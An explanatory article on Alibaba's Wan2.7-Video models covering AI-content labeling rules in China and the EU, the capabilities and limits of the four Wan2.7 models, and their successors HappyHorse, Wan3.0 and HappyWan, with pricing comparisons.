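The European Union's AI Act also divides the work between provider and user. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated video in a form that software can detect, so visible text in the corner would probably not be enough. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes such duties as part of a bargain in which developers may offer general-purpose AI tools fairly freely but must invest in transparency. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), written for the European Commission, examines methods that providers could use.

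The Act requires a business that publishes a deepfake to disclose that AI made or altered it. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, which fits the manager's altered message. Clearly artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive notice.

The provider's duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material. Making the light slightly warmer might fall under this exception, but adding new dialogue almost certainly would not.

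| | Provider | User who publishes | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | visible and hidden labels, with an exception for the visible one | declare and label the content | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | marking that software can detect | disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to mark the output of systems that were on the market before August 2026. Wan2.7 came out in April, so the deadline for marking its clips depends on the final version of that change. The proposal did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes.

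### Are there hidden labels in Wan2.7's clips?

Alibaba documents no hidden label for Wan2.7-Video. The API references describe only the visible mark, although the service may add undocumented metadata. A customer can check by examining a finished file's metadata, but an invisible watermark would be much harder to detect without Alibaba's software.

Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* tells businesses that AI-generated content has needed both visible and invisible identifiers since September 2025, and it describes a separate tool that adds them. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a service that detects and labels such content. A business that publishes Wan2.7 clips in China could use these tools instead of assuming that the file already has a hidden label.

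It would be best to add the label last. Many jobs that suit Wan2.7 involve cutting a clip, editing one shot and rejoining the pieces, and ordinary video software may drop the metadata when it saves the new file. A watermark in the picture is more likely to survive, but compression and cropping can weaken it.

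## The four models compared, and the Alibaba models that followed

The four Wan2.7 models produce similar clips but accept different inputs, which determine how much the user can control.

| | Text-to-video | Image-to-video | Reference-to-video | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | a prompt | a first picture, a first and a last picture, or a clip of 2–10 s | a prompt and one to five reference pictures or clips | a clip of 2–10 s |
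| Optional input | a recording | a prompt; a recording or, for a continuation, a last picture | voice recordings, a first frame | an instruction, up to four reference images (three at launch) |
| Longest result | 15 s | 15 s, including any opening clip | 15 s with pictures only, 10 s with a clip | 10 s |
| Control of shots | the prompt | the prompt | the prompt or a storyboard picture | the original clip, unless the instruction changes the camera |
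| Control of sound | a recording or the prompt | the same, but no recording for a continuation | a voice for each character, but no finished soundtrack | keep the original or leave it to the prompt |
| What fixes a character's identity | the prompt, within one clip | the supplied frames or clip | the same reference files in every job | the original clip and any reference images |

The instruction is in the optional row because Alibaba Cloud marks the prompt as optional even for editing, although without a prompt the model isn't told what to change.

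In all three models that accept clips, supplying one leaves less room for new video.

### Is Wan2.7-Video one model?

Wan2.7-Video consists of four models, though Alibaba announced it as one "comprehensive video generation model". The four are unified mainly in how users access and pay for them. A program sends every job to the same web address and collects the result in the same way, and all four models cost the same per second. But each request must name one model and can use only that model's inputs. For example, a user can't continue a clip and supply a picture of a new character in the same request, because only the image-to-video model continues clips and only the reference-to-video model accepts character pictures.

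The same file needs a different label in each model. A developer labels a clip "first_clip" when asking Alibaba Cloud to continue it and "video" when asking it to edit the clip.

Alibaba has not said whether the four models share one neural network. Their common request format is not evidence that they do, because HappyHorse, a video model from a different Alibaba team, uses the same web address and nearly the same format. Their different limits are only weak evidence of separate networks, since a company can restrict one network in different ways to control costs. Alibaba's older models don't settle the question either. VACE did several tasks with one network, while the Wan Team trained one Wan2.1 network on several image tasks and then refined it for each task.

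### Generating, editing and continuing a scene

Suppose a user wants a 15-second scene in which a woman in a red coat waits at a tram stop and a tram arrives. After seeing the first version, the user decides that the coat should be green. With Wan2.7, this takes three models:

1. The text-to-video model makes a ten-second clip of the woman waiting.
2. The editing model turns the coat green.
3. The image-to-video model continues the edited clip to 15 seconds, adding five seconds in which the tram arrives.

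The user has to plan the edit before making the first clip, because a 15-second clip would be too long for the editing model. At 720p in Beijing, Alibaba bills 10 seconds for the first job, 20 for the second and 15 for the third, so the scene costs 27 yuan.

If the user continued the scene before changing the coat, the 15-second clip would need two editing jobs. The price would rise to 33 yuan, and the coat might come out in two shades of green.

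The third job takes only the green-coat clip and a prompt, so if the woman's brother steps off the tram, the user can't supply his photograph or a recording of his voice. The reference-to-video model accepts both and can start from the last frame of the edited clip, but the movement may slow down where the clips join.

### HappyHorse, from another team

HappyHorse 1.0 appeared on Alibaba's developer platform in the same month as Wan2.7-Video. Alibaba sold two competing video models because two of its teams had each built one. DoNews' *“错过”独立上市后，张迪要在阿里造个可灵plus？* (2026) traces HappyHorse to the Future Life Lab, part of Alibaba's Chinese online shopping business. The lab's head, Zhang Di, had led the development of Kling at Kuaishou and joined Alibaba in late 2025. According to DoNews, the lab and the Wan team had similar aims and overlapping resources.

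On 8 June 2026, Alibaba merged the lab with the division responsible for its Tongyi models, and on 16 July the Wan team moved into Zhang's lab. DoNews bases the July date on a social media post, so that step is less certain.

Like Wan2.7-Video, HappyHorse has four functions that developers call separately, but its editing limit is higher. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse video editing API reference* lists a maximum of five reference images and 15 seconds of output, so a user could change the coat throughout the tram scene in one edit. The service accepts clips of up to 60 seconds but uses only the first 15.

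In return, users give up some control. The editing request has no setting for sound, aspect ratio or prompt rewriting, and prompts are limited to 2,500 characters, half the Wan2.7 limit. The visible mark is on by default, but its text is "Happy Horse", with no mention of AI.

In Alibaba Cloud's sample response, HappyHorse took just under a minute to put a striped sweater on a horse-headed man in a 6.6-second clip. Wan2.7 took almost four minutes to produce its sample, a five-second claymation clip. These are single jobs with different edits, and server load may also explain much of the difference.

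HappyHorse 1.1 followed on 22 June. 华尔街见闻's *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1* lists improvements in movement, consistency, sound and instruction following, but Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V* still gives a maximum video length of 15 seconds. The reseller APIYI lists up to nine reference images for version 1.1 and offers editing only in version 1.0.

### Wan3.0: one name for every task

Wan3.0 went into public testing on 6 August 2026, as 每日经济新闻 reported, and became generally available on 24 August. For the user, it is much closer to a single model than Wan2.7 is. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan3.0 Video Generation* lists text-to-video, image-to-video, references, editing and continuation under one name, "wan3.0-video". A second version, "wan3.0-video-prime", covers the same tasks. The guide reuses several Wan2.7 jobs, including the musician and the passer-by, the baker and the claymation clip, all with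 the same model.

The service chooses the task from the type of file and the wording of the prompt. A supplied clip can be a reference for a new video, a clip to edit or a clip to continue, and all three uses have the same label. Alibaba Cloud therefore tells users to include words such as "remove", "replace" or "extend". A prompt that only describes a woman in a green coat might produce a new scene instead of an edited one. The service could also be passing different tasks to different networks under a single name.

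Wan3.0 makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Alibaba Cloud suggests four to six seconds per shot, so a 30-second clip would have five to seven shots. The detective story had five shots in 15 seconds, so at the suggested pace the extra time mostly makes the shots longer.

When the user supplies video, a single rule replaces Wan2.7's separate limits: the input and the output together can last at most 30 seconds. An edited clip is as long as the original, so the longest clip that Wan3.0 can edit in one job is 15 seconds. For a continuation, the output includes the original clip. If that clip lasts x seconds, the limits on new material are

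Wan2.7: 15 − x seconds

Wan3.0: 30 − 2x seconds

Wan3.0 can therefore add exactly twice as much, so a ten-second clip leaves room for ten new seconds instead of five. But users have to cut a full 30-second clip before the model can edit or continue it, just as they have to cut Wan2.7's 15-second clips before using the Wan2.7 editing model.

Wan3.0 can also generate what happened before a clip, or extend it in both directions. The English guide uses "forward" for adding material before the clip and "backward" for adding it afterwards, the opposite of what many users would expect. The guide also describes a continuation as starting from the clip's last frame. If the model uses only that frame, "braking" could recur at the join.

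### More references, but fewer combinations

A Wan3.0 job can include up to ten pictures, five clips and five recordings, whereas Wan2.7 allows five pictures and clips combined. The higher limit would leave room for a listener and several more props in the scene with the musician. According to EvoLink, a reseller, Wan2.7 ties each voice to a particular picture or clip, while Wan3.0 treats a recording as separate material that the user refers to in the prompt as "Audio 1". This could help with storyboards, because the user can write which of two people in a picture should have the voice.

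Users can supply recordings for edits too, which Wan2.7's editing model doesn't allow. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, a man from a picture replaces a woman in a video and speaks new lines in a voice taken from a recording.

However, Wan3.0 doesn't let users combine fixed first or last frames with any other material. This rules out three combinations that Wan2.7 offers:

- an opening clip with a chosen last frame, as in the scene with the wooden box
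- a first frame with separate pictures of the characters, as in the scene that starts above a blue planet
- a first frame with a recording, as in the graffiti rap

Editors therefore have a reason to stay with Wan2.7 if they need a clip that continues one finished shot and ends on the first frame of the next. Wan3.0 accepts a picture as a looser reference, but only the first-frame and last-frame settings fix exactly what the viewer sees at the start or end of a clip.

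Alibaba Cloud promises that anything the user doesn't mention in an edit will stay the same. But its example, which gives two people new hats and one of them a denim shirt, still ends with an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. Users would be wise to keep including that instruction, as with Wan2.7.

### Documents and slides as input

Wan3.0 also reads text files, PDFs, slides, spreadsheets and public web pages. In one example, the user supplies a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks for a 22-second video with animated charts and a voiceover. The prompt already lists the figures for each region and month, along with the cells they come from, so the charts could be correct even if the model never read the spreadsheet.

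Another example tests reading better. The user supplies an encyclopedia article about the poet Wang Wei and asks in one sentence for an animated film that explains him to first graders. The model has to select the facts itself, which the user then has to check.

An article on 第一财经, which the site tags as advertising for Alibaba Cloud, gives limits of 100 megabytes and 50 pages per document. It also says that Wan3.0's sound quality and on-screen text accuracy could improve. An advertiser has little reason to invent weaknesses, so the point about text is a useful warning for anyone making charts, where one wrong digit can change the message.

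### HappyWan's 45-second clips

HappyWan combines the names of the two product lines. 第一财经 reported its release on 8 December 2026, with clips of up to 45 seconds, up to 70 references and support for dozens of languages and dialects. A 90-second film would need two clips joined together, compared with three from Wan3.0 and six from Wan2.7.

HappyWan also lets users edit by timestamp, specifying the seconds they want to change. According to 快科技's *阿里发布视频大模型HappyWan* (2026), they can change part of the picture or a stretch of time without regenerating the whole video. Users would no longer have to cut out a faulty shot and put it back, but the edited shot may not match the shots around it.

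Neither report breaks down the 70 references into pictures, clips and recordings, or gives the longest clip that HappyWan can edit. Seventy references may be harder to use than five, because each one raises the risk of a mix-up.

### What the later models cost

Wan3.0 and the standard version of HappyWan have the same list prices, according to the 第一财经 advertisement and 快科技.

| Yuan per second | 480p | 720p | 1080p |
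|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.7-Video (Beijing) | not offered | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Wan3.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| HappyWan, standard version | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The newer models cost the same as Wan2.7 at 720p and 20% more at 1080p. The 480p setting makes drafts cheaper, but rerunning at 1080p may not reproduce the draft. A 45-second HappyWan clip costs 27 yuan at 720p or 54 at 1080p, so a failed full-length attempt costs more than a failed 15-second one.

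Supplying video can also cost more with Wan3.0. Wan2.7 charges for at most five seconds of reference clips, and for a continuation it charges only for the finished video. With Wan3.0, EvoLink bills the full length of both the input and the output. If Alibaba does the same, the three jobs for the tram scene would come to 55 billed seconds, or 33 yuan at 720p, compared with 27 yuan for Wan2.7. Generating all 15 seconds at the start and editing them in one job would instead come to 45 billed seconds, or 27 yuan.

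### Which limits remain

| Limit in Wan2.7-Video | HappyHorse | Wan3.0 | HappyWan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clips last at most 15 s | same | 30 s | 45 s |
| Edited clips last at most 10 s | 15 s | 15 s | not announced |
| Five reference pictures and clips | nine pictures (version 1.1) | ten pictures and five clips | 70 references of all kinds |
| A separate model for each task | same | one name for all tasks | not announced |
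| No way to mark the seconds to edit | same | not documented | timestamps |

Alibaba still offered Wan2.7 after Wan3.0 came out. An Alibaba Cloud text-to-video guide whose sample code already uses Wan3.0 recommends the 25 April version of Wan2.7 for customers in mainland China and Singapore, and Wan2.6 for Virginia and Frankfurt. Developers who have built software around Wan2.7 can therefore keep using it for now. If they move to Wan3.0, they will have to change their requests, because the model name, the labels for supplied files and the way of assigning voices are different.
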